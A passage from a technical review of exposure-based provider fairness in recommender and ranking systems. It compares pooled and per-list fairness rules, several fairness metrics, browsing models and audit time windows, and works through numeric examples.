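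The simulation uses a ranker whose scores look accurate for both groups when all requests are pooled. Among items scored 0.4, 60 per cent of group 1's and 44 per cent of group 2's are relevant in one kind of request, compared with 36 and 28 per cent in the other. The ranker therefore undervalues group 1 relative to group 2 in both kinds. But if one-sixth of group 1's items with this score and three-quarters of group 2's appear in the first kind of request, both groups average 40 per cent overall.

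Korevaar and colleagues detect scoring errors by comparing items from different groups that have nearly the same score for the same request. In film ratings, users gave documentaries 0.28 stars more than films that the system had scored the same or slightly higher for the same user. Adjusting the scores separately for each genre reduced the difference to 0.07 stars. The test does not measure how often relevant items reach users.

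Comparing providers only within requests can also hide unfairness. Suppose a music app works badly in Welsh, and most people who would want songs by Welsh bands use it in Welsh. Comparing the bands only with other musicians relevant to the same listeners would show no gap, although the bands reach few of the people who would want them. Controlling for language is reasonable when testing whether the ranking favours other musicians over Welsh ones, but it hides the problem when testing whether the app gives Welsh musicians an equal chance. Prost and colleagues leave the choice of characteristics to each application, so a platform can choose the ones that make its gap smallest.

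Equal opportunity compares rates over all users, so the aggregate gap tests it directly, and the per-user gap helps explain a failure. Because the TikTok study by Dong and colleagues also pooled users, it can't show whether young adults had an advantage because TikTok ranked their videos higher for the same viewers or because their audience was easier to serve. Platforms that publish only one of the two gaps leave such questions open.

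A further argument for pooling is that fairness in every list can cost users a lot without giving any provider more exposure. In *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance* (2021), the example can be run with ten users, ten items and one place per list. Each user has a different favourite, worth 1, and the other nine items are worth one-ninth each. Showing everyone their favourite gives every item one impression. A rule of equal exposure within every list also gives each item one impression on average, but users get only a fifth of the value. If exposure in each list is proportional to relevance instead, users keep 56 per cent. (The paper's formula gives 61 per cent, but its probabilities add up to more than one.)

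This is a strong objection to demographic parity within lists. It's weaker against equal opportunity, which doesn't require a favourite and a barely suitable item to get equal exposure. If only the favourites count as relevant, showing them already satisfies equal opportunity.

Rules for separate lists are also simpler to run, because the system can apply them to each request without knowing what other users have seen. When a rule pools exposure across users, the best list for one user depends on everyone else's lists. *Fast online ranking with fairness of exposure* (Usunier, Do and Dohmatob, 2022) shows that the system can handle this by keeping running totals and adjusting the scores as requests arrive. This takes little computation compared with the sorting the system already does, so convenience is no longer a good reason to avoid pooled rules.

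### What both averages can hide

*Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation* (Wu, Mitra and colleagues, 2022) describes a job site where men see only high-paying jobs and women see only low-paying ones. There are two men, two women and two jobs of each kind, and every job is relevant to every person. Each list contains one job, drawn at random from the two high-paying jobs for a man or the two low-paying jobs for a woman. Every job gets the same total exposure, so the aggregate gap between high-paying and low-paying jobs is zero. The gap is +0.5 for each man and −0.5 for each woman, and these cancel, so the per-user gap is also zero. An employer with a high-paying job gets as much exposure as any other employer but never reaches a woman.

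Wu and colleagues measure the difference between each user's exposure to a group of items and a target, then square the differences before averaging so that positive and negative ones can't cancel. They also show that a system that meets the target for every user meets it overall. The example of Xavier and Yasmin is consistent with this result because the target already allows for competition. It would be 10 per cent for each of Xavier's songs and 50 per cent for each of Yasmin's, and the system meets both. Orange's lower overall rate then counts as fair because its target is lower too. Whether fair lists add up to a fair whole therefore depends partly on whether competition is an acceptable reason for less exposure.

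Recent papers still often begin with pooled exposure. *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* (2026) adds up each provider's exposure over all users and compares the total with a preset target. The paper calls this equal opportunity, but giving every provider an equal chance of exposure is demographic parity unless the target reflects how many users would want each provider's items. *Beyond Exposure* (2026) argues that equal exposure need not bring equal income, because the value of exposure can vary. In the music app, a place in an active listener's list may earn a musician more than a place in a casual listener's.

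Balagopalan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What's in a Query*, criticise expected totals because equal totals can involve very different risks. A provider with a 50 per cent chance of attention on each of two requests has the same expected total as one who is certain of attention on one request and gets none on the other, but the first provider ends up with nothing a quarter of the time. Their measure therefore compares whole distributions of attention and relevance. It also reports the result for the worst-treated individual instead of an average.

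Total exposure also counts harmful attention the same as helpful attention. Suppose two dentists are equally relevant to searches for good dentists and to searches for dentists with complaints against them. If one comes first in all the favourable searches and the other in all the unfavourable ones, their total exposure can be equal while one gains patients and the other loses them. Balagopalan and colleagues call the risk of being falsely reassured by such totals "fairwashing", and they adjust fairness measures for whether a search is favourable or unfavourable to the people it lists.

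## How is exposure measured over many recommendations?

To audit exposure, an auditor takes many recommendation lists, converts each position into an amount of exposure, and adds up what each provider group received. The auditor then compares these totals with a target, the exposure the groups should have received. Researchers mostly agree on how to calculate the totals but disagree about the target, and the same system can pass with one target and fail with another.

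### From lists to totals

A platform can take the lists from its logs. Researchers without logs usually hide part of each user's history in an old dataset, train a recommender on the rest and treat the hidden items as relevant. Nguyen, Aliannejadi and colleagues (2025), in *A Reproducibility Study of Product-side Fairness in Bundle Recommendation*, hid 20 per cent of users' choices in this way to test systems that recommend bundles, such as playlists and outfits. If the ranking policy is random, one list per request isn't enough. Wu and colleagues, for example, drew 100 lists for each user and averaged the exposure.

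A browsing model converts positions into exposure. The models described so far give each position a fixed value, but Diaz and colleagues also use one in which a relevant item reduces the exposure of everything below it, because some users find what they want and stop. If γ = 0.5 and half the users stop at a relevant item, the second position has an exposure of 0.25 when the item above it is relevant and 0.5 when it is not.

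The auditor then has to decide whom to credit with the exposure. Nguyen and colleagues split a bundle's exposure equally among its items. Playlists in their music data average 78 songs, and each song in a playlist of that length gets one seventy-eighth of the playlist's exposure.

The rest of the calculation uses the example of Ana, Ben and Chloe, who each see two of six videos. First place now counts as 1 and second place as 0.5. Systems 1 and 2 are unchanged, and System 3 is new.

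| User | Videos the user wants | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | a1, a2, a3, b1 | a1, b1 | a1, a2 | a1, b2 |
| Ben | a1, a2, a3, b1, b2 | a2, b2 | b1, a3 | a2, b3 |
| Chloe | a1, a2, b3 | a1, b3 | a1, b3 | a1, b1 |

System 3 shows group B's videos only to people who don't want them. The last two systems are random. System 4 draws two of the videos the user wants, in random order, and System 5 draws two from all six videos.

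Systems 1, 2 and 3 all give group A a total exposure of 3 and group B a total of 1.5, so group totals cannot distinguish them. System 4 gives A 3.025 and B 1.475, and System 5 gives each group 2.25.

### Three ratios between groups

Singh and Joachims proposed three conditions for fair exposure. Let E(g) be the average exposure of group g's items, U(g) their average relevance, and C(g) their average click rate, where an item's click rate is its exposure times its relevance. Each condition requires a ratio to equal 1:

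- demographic parity: E(A) ÷ E(B)
- disparate treatment: [E(A) ÷ U(A)] ÷ [E(B) ÷ U(B)]
- disparate impact: [C(A) ÷ U(A)] ÷ [C(B) ÷ U(B)]

The last two names come from thinking of a recommendation as a treatment and the click as its effect. Singh and Joachims wrote the conditions for a single request, but Nguyen and colleagues average over all users first. The table below uses their version.

| Ratio of A to B | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | System 4 | System 5 |
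|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.05 | 1 |
| Disparate treatment | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.03 | 0.5 |
| Disparate impact | 1 | 1 | infinite | 1.03 | 1 |

Despite its name, the disparate-impact ratio is the one that tests equal opportunity. Unwanted videos get no clicks, so C(g) includes only the exposure of wanted videos, and dividing it by U(g) gives their average exposure. Under System 3, that average is 3 ÷ 8 = 0.375 for group A and zero for group B.

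System 3 gets a perfect score on the disparate-treatment ratio because the ratio counts group B's exposure to people who don't want its videos. System 5 scores worse, even though it draws from all six videos and so gives every wanted video the same chance. Exposure proportional to relevance is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for equal opportunity. The two ratios agree for Systems 1, 2 and 4 only because those systems never show an unwanted video.

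System 1 failed equal opportunity when both places counted equally, but it passes here because it always puts group B second, where a video gets half the exposure. System 4 is slightly off because Ben's five wanted videos compete for two places, the same number as Chloe's three.

For the six job applicants, sorting by relevance gives a disparate-treatment ratio of about 1.75 in favour of the men. Singh and Joachims also tried the conditions on 25 news articles from two sources. Sorting by relevance put the second source's top article in fifth place, and demographic parity moved the source up to first or second. The original order was already almost fair under the disparate-treatment condition. Demographic parity reduced the ranking's usefulness to readers the most, disparate impact reduced it less, and disparate treatment reduced it very little.

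Ratios are awkward when a group's figure is zero, as with System 3, but cross-multiplying avoids the division. The resulting measure is the exposure of A's wanted videos times the number of B's wanted pairings, minus the exposure of B's wanted videos times the number of A's wanted pairings. It is 3 × 4 − 1.5 × 8 = 0 for Systems 1 and 2, and 3 × 4 − 0 × 8 = 12 for System 3. *Exposure-Based Reinforcement Learning to Rank* (2026) lists a measure without division among the current alternatives to ratios.

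### Distance from a target

Diaz and colleagues set each item's target for each request to its expected exposure under the ideal policy described earlier, which shuffles the relevant items at the top. Ana's four wanted videos would share an exposure of 1.5, so each has a target of 0.375. The targets are 0.3 for each of Ben's five and 0.5 for each of Chloe's three, and unwanted videos have a target of zero. If relevance is graded, items of the same grade equally share the exposure of the positions they would occupy. With γ = 0.5, one excellent item has a target of 1, and two good items below it each have a target of (0.5 + 0.25) ÷ 2 = 0.375.

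The error for a request is the squared difference between actual exposure ε and target exposure ε*, added up over items. It splits into three terms:

Σ(ε − ε*)² = Σε² − 2Σεε* + Σε*².

The first term is the disparity, which grows as exposure piles up on a few items. The second is the relevance term, which is larger when exposure goes to relevant items. The third doesn't depend on the system. The best possible error is zero. These are the averages for the three users:

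| | System 1 | System 2 | System 3 | System 4 | System 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disparity (lower is better) | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| Relevance (higher is better) | 1.18 | 1.18 | 0.78 | 1.18 | 0.75 |
| Error | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.05 | 0 | 0.21 |

The error flags System 3, which the disparate-treatment ratio passed. But System 5 has a smaller error than Systems 1 and 2, even though a third of its recommendations are unwanted and all of theirs are wanted. This can also happen in a huge catalogue. With γ = 0.5 and an endless list, shuffling the catalogue at random gives a smaller error than always showing the same perfect list, once at least six items are relevant. An auditor who reports only the error can therefore rate random recommendations above relevant ones, so the two terms have to be reported separately.

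Diaz and colleagues plot relevance against disparity. They start from a fixed ranking, add more and more randomness, and record how much relevance remains at each level of disparity. The area under this curve summarises how well a system trades one for the other. On 10,000 search queries, a model trained to reduce the error had an area of 0.238, compared with 0.229 for two standard ways of training, a gain of 3.9 per cent. Training for demographic parity between three groups of web pages made a larger difference, raising the area for that goal to 0.178, from 0.112 and 0.108 with the standard methods.

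For groups, one adds up the exposure of each group's items and sets a target for the total. The target can be equal exposure, exposure in proportion to the groups' shares of the population, exposure in proportion to relevance, or a minimum. In the earlier example of three creators, a minimum of 10 per cent for each creator would give Creator 2 the 21 recommendations needed to stay on the platform, but it would also give 21 to the unpopular Creator 3.

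De Pasquale and colleagues compare this with a floor on the ratio of exposure to relevance. Fifty-nine users would want Creator 2 and only one would want Creator 3, so a floor of 0.36 gives Creator 2 about 21 recommendations and Creator 3 less than one. They add that a plain exposure floor may still be right if an unpopular creator is the only one representing some viewpoint.

### Comparing items in pairs

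The measures so far require knowing, or estimating, which items each user wants. Beutel and colleagues need only a click on one of two items. Their measure for comparisons between groups is

accuracy(g) = P(the clicked item scores higher than the unclicked one | the clicked item is from group g and the other is not).

Fairness requires the same accuracy for both groups. The comparison includes only clicks that led to a similar level of engagement, such as time spent or a purchase, because otherwise clickbait would count as much as an item that users valued.

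A model can predict each group's average click rate correctly and still rank the groups unfairly. Suppose users click 6 per cent of group A's items and 5 per cent of group B's, and the model predicts its group's rate for every item. Every item from A then ranks above every item from B, so the accuracy is 100 per cent for A and zero for B.

In the video example, we can treat wanted videos as clicked and unwanted ones as unclicked, and count a pair as half right if neither video is in the list. System 1 is then 69 per cent accurate for group A and 100 per cent for group B. System 3 is 50 per cent accurate for both, so it passes, although group B's wanted videos never appear. This is partly because group B's figure comes from a single pair. Ana and Ben want every video from group A, so they have no unwanted video from that group to compare with a wanted one from group B.

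More generally, the measure ignores where in the list a mistake happens. Beutel and colleagues prove that equal accuracy over all pairs gives clicked items the same average position in both groups. But with γ = 0.5, an item that alternates between first and ninth place gets about eight times the exposure of one that is always fifth, even though their average positions are the same.

In the production experiment at Google, the sensitive group made up about 0.2 per cent of items. The table shows how much higher accuracy was for all other items than for that group.

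| Comparison | Before | After the fairness term |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 8.3% | 2.5% |
| Pairs within a group | 14.9% | 16.7% |
| Pairs between groups | 35.6% | 2.6% |

The fairness term penalised the model during training if its ability to pick the clicked item depended on the item's group. Beutel and colleagues applied the term only to pairs of items from different groups, so the gap within groups remained, as one would expect. That gap arose partly because the small group's items were hard to tell apart. When they removed very similar pairs, they found no meaningful difference.

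Before the change, the system ranked the small group's items above others about as often as users preferred them. Exposure was roughly proportional to clicks, yet the accuracy gap was 35.6 per cent. This is strong evidence from a working system that proportional exposure doesn't guarantee equal opportunity. After the change, the system ranked the group's items above others more often than users preferred them, and accuracy for the other items fell. Overall engagement didn't change noticeably in most of the live tests, but the group was too small to affect it much.

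### Crossing groups of users with groups of providers

To find providers who reach only some kinds of user, Wu and colleagues group users as well as items. Let D be a group of items, V a group of users, and ε(u, d) the expected exposure of item d to user u. Their most general measure is

For each pair of a user group V and an item group D, GG takes the average of ε(u, d) − ε*(u, d) over users u in V and items d in D, and squares it. It then averages these squares over all pairs.

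The first letter stands for the users and the second for the items. Replacing groups (G) with individuals (I), or the user groups with all users together (A), gives the other five measures: II, IG, GI, AI and AG. For example, IG compares each user's exposure to each group of items with its target. II is the error measure from Diaz and colleagues, averaged over users and items. The best score on each of the six measures is zero.

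Wu and colleagues compare six versions of the job site described earlier, with its two men, two women and four jobs. Each person should see each job a quarter of the time. In the table, each person instead sees two of the jobs half the time each and never sees the other two.

| Who sees what | Measures above zero |
|---|---|
| Everyone sees one high-paying and one low-paying job, and each sex covers all four jobs | II |
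| One man and one woman see only high-paying jobs, the other two only low-paying ones | II, IG |
| Men see one job of each kind, women see the other two | II, GI |
| Everyone sees the same two jobs, one of each kind | II, GI, AI |
| Men see only high-paying jobs, women only low-paying ones | II, IG, GI, GG |
| Everyone sees only high-paying jobs | all six |

Every score above zero is (0.5 − 0.25)² = 0.0625, so II is the same in all six rows and can't distinguish a harmless pattern from a segregated one. On the site where men see one high-paying and one low-paying job and women see the other two, all four employers have the same total exposure, and everybody sees high-paying and low-paying jobs equally often, but two employers never reach a woman. GI detects this because it compares each job's exposure among men and among women separately with its target.

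A system that scores zero on II also scores zero on the other five measures. Zero on either IG or GI implies zero on GG, and zero on either GG or AI implies zero on AG. None of these implications holds in reverse. AG is the closest of the six to a pooled group total and the easiest to satisfy.

For the three video users, AG is almost zero under Systems 1, 2 and 3. IG is nearly twelve times as high under System 2 as under System 1, because Ana sees too much of group A and Ben too little. But System 3 has the same IG score as System 1, because IG adds up a group's exposure whether or not the user wants the videos. Grouping the items therefore brings back the flaw of the disparate-treatment ratio. The joint measures could test equal opportunity only if they were restricted to relevant items.

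A system trained to optimise only GG would not learn what individuals like, so Wu and colleagues trained a model on film ratings to optimise both GG and II. Weighting the two equally lowered GG significantly on both datasets, while II and recommendation quality got only slightly worse.

### Measures of concentration

The Gini index needs neither provider groups nor relevance. With the exposures of n providers in order from the smallest, x₁, to the largest, xₙ, it is

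G = Σ(2i − n − 1)xᵢ ÷ (n × Σxᵢ).

The best score on the index is 0. If each video has its own provider, the index is 0.43 under Systems 1, 2 and 3. The top provider's share is also the same under all three, at 44 per cent. So you can't tell from either figure that System 3 never shows a wanted video from group B.

The index can't test equal opportunity for two reasons. It stays the same if two groups of the same size swap exposure, so it can't show which group gets more exposure. It also counts every difference in exposure as inequality, including differences in how many people want an item. Suppose 1,000 people would want one song and ten would want another, and each song reaches a tenth of the people who would want it. The songs have equal opportunity, but their exposures are 100 and 1, so the Gini index is 0.49, close to the maximum of 0.5 for two songs. System 5, which ignores what users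 want, has a perfect score of 0.

*Inequality and Inequity in Network-based Ranking and Recommendation Algorithms* (2021) measures inequality among individuals separately from inequity between groups. It uses the Gini index for inequality and a score based on the minority's share of the top places for inequity. A system can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

Concentration is still worth measuring, because an equal-opportunity ratio could fail to show it if a few accounts in each group received most of that group's exposure. *Exposure Inequality in People Recommender Systems* (2021) simulates systems that suggest whom to follow on a social network. In one network, the top 1 per cent of accounts had more than 75 per cent of the exposure after five rounds of recommendations.

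The result also depends on whether one counts items or their creators. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026) calculates the Gini index for both. If a platform shows six posts once each, and one creator made five of them and another made the sixth, the index is 0 for posts but 0.33 for creators.

### Which measures and targets are in use?

*Beyond Exposure* reports that the most common fairness measure in current online ranking algorithms compares cumulative exposure with relevance. Pairwise measures are also still in use, and *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) treats pairwise fairness as one of the three main perspectives, alongside group fairness and exposure fairness. For individual items, *Robustness Analysis of Pareto-based Joint Evaluation of Fairness and Relevance* (2026) separates measures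 based only on exposure from those that also include relevance. One exposure-only measure is the fraction of items that appear at least as often as they would if the system divided its places equally. Under Systems 1, 2 and 3, five of the six videos appear at least that often.

Several recent papers use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

D = Σp × ln(p ÷ t),

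where p is a group's share of exposure and t its target share. Under Systems 1, 2 and 3, group A has two-thirds of the exposure. If the target is half for each group, the divergence is 0.06. If the target follows relevance, two-thirds of which belongs to group A, it is 0. The formula is the same in both cases, so a reader who knows only that a paper reports this divergence doesn't yet know what kind of fairness it tested.

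The label "equal opportunity" is also unreliable. Nguyen and colleagues compared popular and unpopular bundles with six measures, leaving out measures designed for single lists because one list can hardly be fair by itself. They class four of the six as equal opportunity: the disparate-treatment ratio, the disparate-impact ratio, the squared error and its relevance term. Only the disparate-impact ratio of these four compares the exposure of relevant items between groups. They class the other two, the parity ratio and the disparity term, as statistical parity. Their conclusions about fairness varied considerably with the measure.

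*The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation* (2026) uses a measure accurately named Equality of Exposure, which is 1 when all items appear equally often and does not account for relevance. *Post-hoc Provider Fairness Adaptation via Hierarchical Exposure Alignment* sets a target of equal exposure for every provider but calls it equal opportunity. On its beer-rating data, this target would give each of the 1,645 brewers 1/1,645 of the exposure, regardless of how many drinkers would like that brewer's beers.

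The experiments in that paper don't quite follow this target either. They divide providers by past exposure into a top 20 per cent, a middle 60 per cent and a bottom 20 per cent, and aim to give each group a third of the total, so a provider in the middle is due a third as much exposure as one at the top or bottom. With this target, the Gini index for brewers fell from 0.94 to 0.85, and a standard measure of recommendation quality fell by 13 per cent. The experimenters calculated that quality measure from choices they had hidden from the model, so they already had the relevance data needed to compare how often each group's beers were recommended to drinkers who wanted them.

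## How far can exposure measures be trusted?

An auditor's choice of fairness measure matters, because measures often rank the same systems differently in tests on real search and recommendation data. Some scores also depend heavily on the browsing model, or have a best value that no real system could reach.

### Do the measures agree?

Raj and Ekstrand (2021), in *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics*, applied the main measures of provider-group fairness to four sets of results. In the first, four algorithms recommended books to 5,000 GoodReads users. The groups were female and male authors, and five books per user, hidden from the algorithms, served as the relevant items. The other three sets came from a public evaluation of 42 search systems for academic papers, submitted by research teams. These sets grouped authors by the economic development of their countries.

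Raj and Ekstrand used Kendall's tau to compare how each pair of measures ranked the systems. They found no clear consensus, and measures that agreed on one set of results often disagreed on another. In an earlier version of the study, the most consistent pair was the squared error of Diaz and colleagues and a parity measure with a target of equal exposure. In the final version, *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Results* (2022), it was a parity measure and a score based on the ranked group fairness test. So even the rare agreements seem to depend on the data and on details of the calculation.

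The GoodReads result is weak evidence by itself, because four algorithms can be ordered in only 24 ways, so two unrelated measures would produce the same order one time in 24. One of the search tasks had 23 systems, so its result deserves more weight. Some disagreement is also normal because parity and equal opportunity are different goals. Schumacher, Lutz and colleagues (2022) add that the measures are hard to compare because researchers designed them for different applications.

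But measures with the same goal can disagree too. Kuhlman, Gerych and Rundensteiner write in *Measuring Group Advantage* (2021) that it was unclear whether even the basic parity measures all measure the same thing, or when their results would differ. They can differ when a group makes few items. If a minority makes 2 per cent of the items and all of them are ranked at the bottom, its share of the top places is 0 instead of 2 per cent. A measure based on the difference between these shares gives a gap of only two percentage points, while a ratio gives zero, showing that the group has none of the top places.

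For equal opportunity over many lists, Raj and Ekstrand recommend the squared error and its relevance term because these can handle more than two groups and providers who belong partly to several. However, they apply these measures to each group's total exposure, which does not ensure that the measures test equal opportunity. Like IG, the measures would miss the unfairness of System 3 in the video example.

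Missing relevance labels also make exposure measures less reliable. Raj and Ekstrand acknowledge that treating items of unknown relevance as irrelevant is simple but biased. When labels are scarce, they suggest the measure from *Equity of Attention*, but it uses the system's own relevance predictions, which makes the audit circular.

When an author's gender is unknown, an auditor can treat "unknown" as a third group, or count the exposure of that author's books but leave them out of the comparison. Raj and Ekstrand had to drop the measures by Yang and Stoyanovich, partly because those measures give a perfect score to any list with fewer than ten items whose group is known.

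Ratios that involve a zero can be infinite or undefined, so for the final study Raj and Ekstrand replaced them with smoothed logarithms of ratios. The simplest smoothing adds a small constant to both figures, but then the constant largely determines the result. For System 3's figures of 0.375 and zero, adding 0.01 gives a ratio of 38.5, and adding 0.001 gives 376.

### When the browsing model decides the result

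Suppose every listener wants four songs from group A and four from group B, and each list has five places. System S puts one song from A first and four from B below it. System T gives A the first and fourth places and B the other three. The groups have the same number of relevant songs, so under equal opportunity they should get equal exposure.

| Browsing model | System S | System T | Fairer system |
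|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric, γ = 0.5 | A ahead by 7% | A ahead by 38% | S |
| Geometric, γ = 0.8 | B ahead by 136% | B ahead by 22% | T |
| Logarithmic discount | B ahead by 95% | B ahead by 6% | T |

The lists are the same in every row. System S looks almost perfectly fair with γ = 0.5 but heavily favours group B under the other two models, which give more weight to the lower places. A platform that could choose the browsing model after seeing the results could therefore choose whether its system looks fair.

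Raj and Ekstrand found that real results are also sensitive to assumptions about how users browse. When they switched between browsing models, each with its default settings, the squared error and the disparate-impact ratio changed the most. Almost every measure changed with the assumed probability that a user stops at a given position, and the disparate-impact ratio, which tests equal opportunity, was extremely sensitive to it.

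An auditor can test the browsing model by tracking users' eyes or by moving the same item between positions and counting clicks. If several models fit the evidence, the auditor should calculate the gap under each of them. A verdict that holds under all of them deserves much more trust than any single score. In the example above, the models lead to different verdicts.

Assuming a single column is also wrong for many services, such as streaming platforms and image searches, which show items in a grid. Eye-tracking studies suggest that attention declines more slowly in a grid than in a list. Users also skip whole rows, and in some studies they look mostly at the middle. *Towards Measuring Fairness in Grid Layout in Recommender Systems* (Raj and Ekstrand, 2023) adapts the usual browsing models to this behaviour. One of its models multiplies an item's geometric exposure by a constant, 1.9 by default,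 for every row further down.

With this constant and γ = 0.5, the screen layout determines which group gets more exposure from System S's list. In a single column without the correction, group A is ahead by 7 per cent. In a grid three columns wide, B is ahead by 11 per cent, and when a phone rearranges the same five songs into two columns, B is ahead by 44 per cent. Some apps instead cut off the columns that don't fit, so the songs in them get no exposure. Raj and Ekstrand conclude that measuring fairness requires a model of attention for each layout. An auditor would then need to know the layout in which each user saw each list, which a log of positions doesn't record.

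### Scores that no system can reach

A fairness score means little unless one knows the best and worst scores a real system could get. Rampisela and colleagues examined this in a series of papers, mostly on measures of fairness to individual items. One flaw they identify is "non-realisability", meaning that the theoretical best or worst score cannot be achieved.

The Gini index can be high because there are too few places to show every item. Suppose that a music app has 5,000 songs and shows ten to each of 100 users. Those lists have only 1,000 places, so at least 4,000 songs don't appear, and the lowest possible Gini index is 0.8. The worst possible system shows everybody the same ten songs and scores 0.998. A score of 0.85 is therefore close to the best that this app could achieve, even though it looks terrible on a scale from 0 to 1. Rescaling by the achievable range gives (0.85 − 0.8)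 ÷ 0.198, or about 0.25.

Other measures fail in different ways. Entropy, a measure of how evenly exposure is spread, uses the logarithm of each item's share, which is undefined for items that never appear. Another measure checks only whether an item appears, so a song shown once counts as much as one shown a million times. A third is the fraction of items that get at least an equal share of the places, with that share rounded down to a whole number. In the music app, an equal share is 0.2 appearances, which rounds down to zero, so every system gets a perfect score, including the one that shows everybody the same ten songs. Rampisela and colleagues found corrections for the first two flaws but not the third.

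Measures that combine fairness with relevance seem more promising for equal opportunity, but they have weaknesses too. In *Can We Trust Recommender System Fairness Evaluation?* (2024), a paper included in the thesis, Rampisela and colleagues tested such measures on four datasets and four recommenders. Most of the measures correlated weakly with one another, and some contradicted each other. The measures also responded less to changes in position than ordinary measures of relevance or fairness, and their scores clustered at the low end of the scale.

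Averaging over a large catalogue can produce such tiny scores. The measure that Wu and colleagues call II averages the squared error over all items. With 10,000 items and γ = 0.5, even the worst possible system scores below 0.0003, so a company could truthfully report an "unfairness of 0.0002" for a very unfair system. The guidelines in the 2024 paper advise caution with these measures because the measures contradict each other and cover such a small range in practice.

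A 2025 paper in the thesis instead proposes measuring how far a system is from the Pareto frontier, the best combinations of relevance and fairness that any system could achieve on a given dataset. This solves the problem of unreachable scores, but calculating the frontier requires knowing which items are relevant to each user. The method therefore suits tests on old datasets better than audits of working platforms.

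Another of the 2025 papers, *Stairway to Fairness*, compares group and individual fairness in how good recommendations are for users. It does not directly cover items or their providers. It found that recommendations can be very fair to groups of users but very unfair to individuals. The same can happen to providers. For example, System 2 gives the two groups of video makers equal rates but never shows b2.

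### Lists whose exposure nobody can estimate

All browsing models are less reliable for lists in which one item stands out. If one paper in a list of search results has 20,000 citations and the others have about 50, readers may look at it first wherever it appears. It then gets more attention than its position suggests, and the other papers probably get less. Heuss and colleagues argue that the exposure in such a list is unknown, so nobody can tell whether a ranking policy that uses that list is fair.

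The proposed remedy is to show fewer lists in which an item stands out. An item stands out only in comparison with its neighbours, so moving it to another list can solve the problem. The method first splits the matrix of position probabilities into lists in the usual way. It keeps the lists in which nothing stands out, adds the others back together into a new matrix, and splits that matrix in a different way. After 20 rounds it adds the remaining lists to the policy, because dropping them would upset the balance of exposure.

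Heuss and colleagues tested this on searches for academic papers. They counted a paper as standing out if its citation count was more than 2.5 standard deviations from the average for the ten papers shown. In the larger of their two datasets, the share of lists containing such a paper fell from 39 per cent after one round to 20 per cent after 20 rounds, with no loss in the quality of the results or measured fairness. With Plackett–Luce sampling, the share was 47 per cent.

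The fewer lists are unknown, the more narrowly an auditor can estimate an item's exposure. Suppose an item has an average exposure of 0.5 in the lists that follow the browsing model, and could have any exposure from 0 to 1 in the rest. If 39 per cent of lists are unknown, its expected exposure lies between 0.31 and 0.70. If 20 per cent are unknown, it lies between 0.40 and 0.60, which is still wide enough to hide a substantial gap between two groups.

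The method is also less useful in the most common kind of audit, which compares two groups of providers. Policies that are fair to two groups often mix only two lists, like the alternating lists of men and women in the example by Singh and Joachims, so there is little to reshuffle. The test for items that stand out also fails on short lists. An extreme value increases the standard deviation, so in a list of seven or fewer items nothing can be more than 2.5 standard deviations from the average, and the test would miss even a picture ten times as large as its six neighbours.

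### How long may a provider wait?

When a measure adds up exposure over time, the choice of period can determine the result. Suppose two equally relevant singers compete for the same request. One ranks first from January to June, and the other from July to December. With γ = 0.5, the singer in first place gets twice the other's exposure every month, but their totals for the year are equal. An annual audit would find no unfairness, even if the singer who ranked second until June had run out of money in March.

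The rotation that Biega and colleagues simulated with Airbnb listings has the same weakness on a smaller scale. At 100 requests a day, the last Hong Kong host in a queue of 4,529 would wait 45 days for a turn, and an auditor's score would depend on the day of the audit.

Randomising each list makes such a long wait unlikely for popular requests, but not for rare ones. Heuss and colleagues acknowledge that a policy like theirs is fair only in expectation and works best for requests that users repeat often. If a coin toss decides which of two singers comes first, and users make the request three times a month, the same singer will come first all three times in one month out of four, on average.

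Recent papers tend to discount older recommendations more for users than for providers. To measure recommendation quality for users, *Beyond Exposure* and the related 2026 paper *Equity vs. Equality* use a score in which older lists can count for less. In *Equity vs. Equality*, a list's weight shrinks by a factor of 0.995 with each new request, so a list from 1,000 requests ago has less than 1 per cent of its original weight. But both papers count old exposure in full when measuring fairness to providers. A good month a year ago can therefore make up for a provider's bad month now, but not for a user's.

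Short periods have a drawback too, because they contain less data. If a month provides just enough slots (440) to detect a share of 24 per cent instead of 30, a gap would have to be about twice as large for a weekly audit to detect it. It makes sense to calculate the gap over several periods and to report the longest time that any provider with relevant items went without exposure.

### Is exposure what providers want?

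Most musicians value exposure in recommendation lists because it leads to listeners, income or a reputation. In the critical review *Fair Ranking* (2022), Patro, Porcaro and colleagues argue that most research ignores the gap between a high position and what the provider gains from it. They also object to treating fairness over time as a simple sum across rankings, because the effects of one ranking spill over into others and build up.

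Suppose two singers each get 1,000 views in a year, one in January and the other in December. If one view in 50 wins a follower, and each follower plays one song a month starting the next month, the first singer's 20 followers produce 220 plays by the end of the year and the second singer's produce none. Yet the two singers' annual exposure is equal. The recommender will probably also learn from the 220 plays and show the first singer more often the next year.

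*Beyond Exposure* tries to include such differences by multiplying exposure by its value in context. If a view at lunchtime is worth five times as much to a restaurant as one mid-afternoon, two restaurants with equal exposure can differ fivefold in income. The paper proposes making each provider's total income proportional to relevance, and presents an algorithm that aims for this. In simulations whose values came partly from real advertising and shopping logs, the algorithm distributed income more fairly than adapted versions of earlier methods.

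Providers may also want different things. Tu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Equity vs. Equality*, suggest that a new brand may mainly want to be seen, while an established one cares more about sales. They give each provider one value for a view, v_e, and another for a sale, v_b. If a user sees an item with probability p and would buy it with probability r, the recommendation is worth

p × (v_e + r × v_b).

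Fairness then means that the ratio of total gain to the target agreed with the platform is the same for every provider. If v_e is 1, v_b is 0 and the target is the average relevance of the provider's items, this becomes the familiar rule that exposure should be proportional to relevance.

Tu and colleagues tested their algorithm, EquityRank, on public data about beers, Amazon products and businesses in Alaska. The table shows the lowest unfairness each method achieved on their measure, where zero is best. The "simple rule" picks the provider furthest below its target and recommends that provider's most relevant item.

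| Dataset | Sorting by relevance | Best exposure-based method | Simple rule | EquityRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musical instruments | 138,000 | 4,020 | 0.126 | 0.101 |
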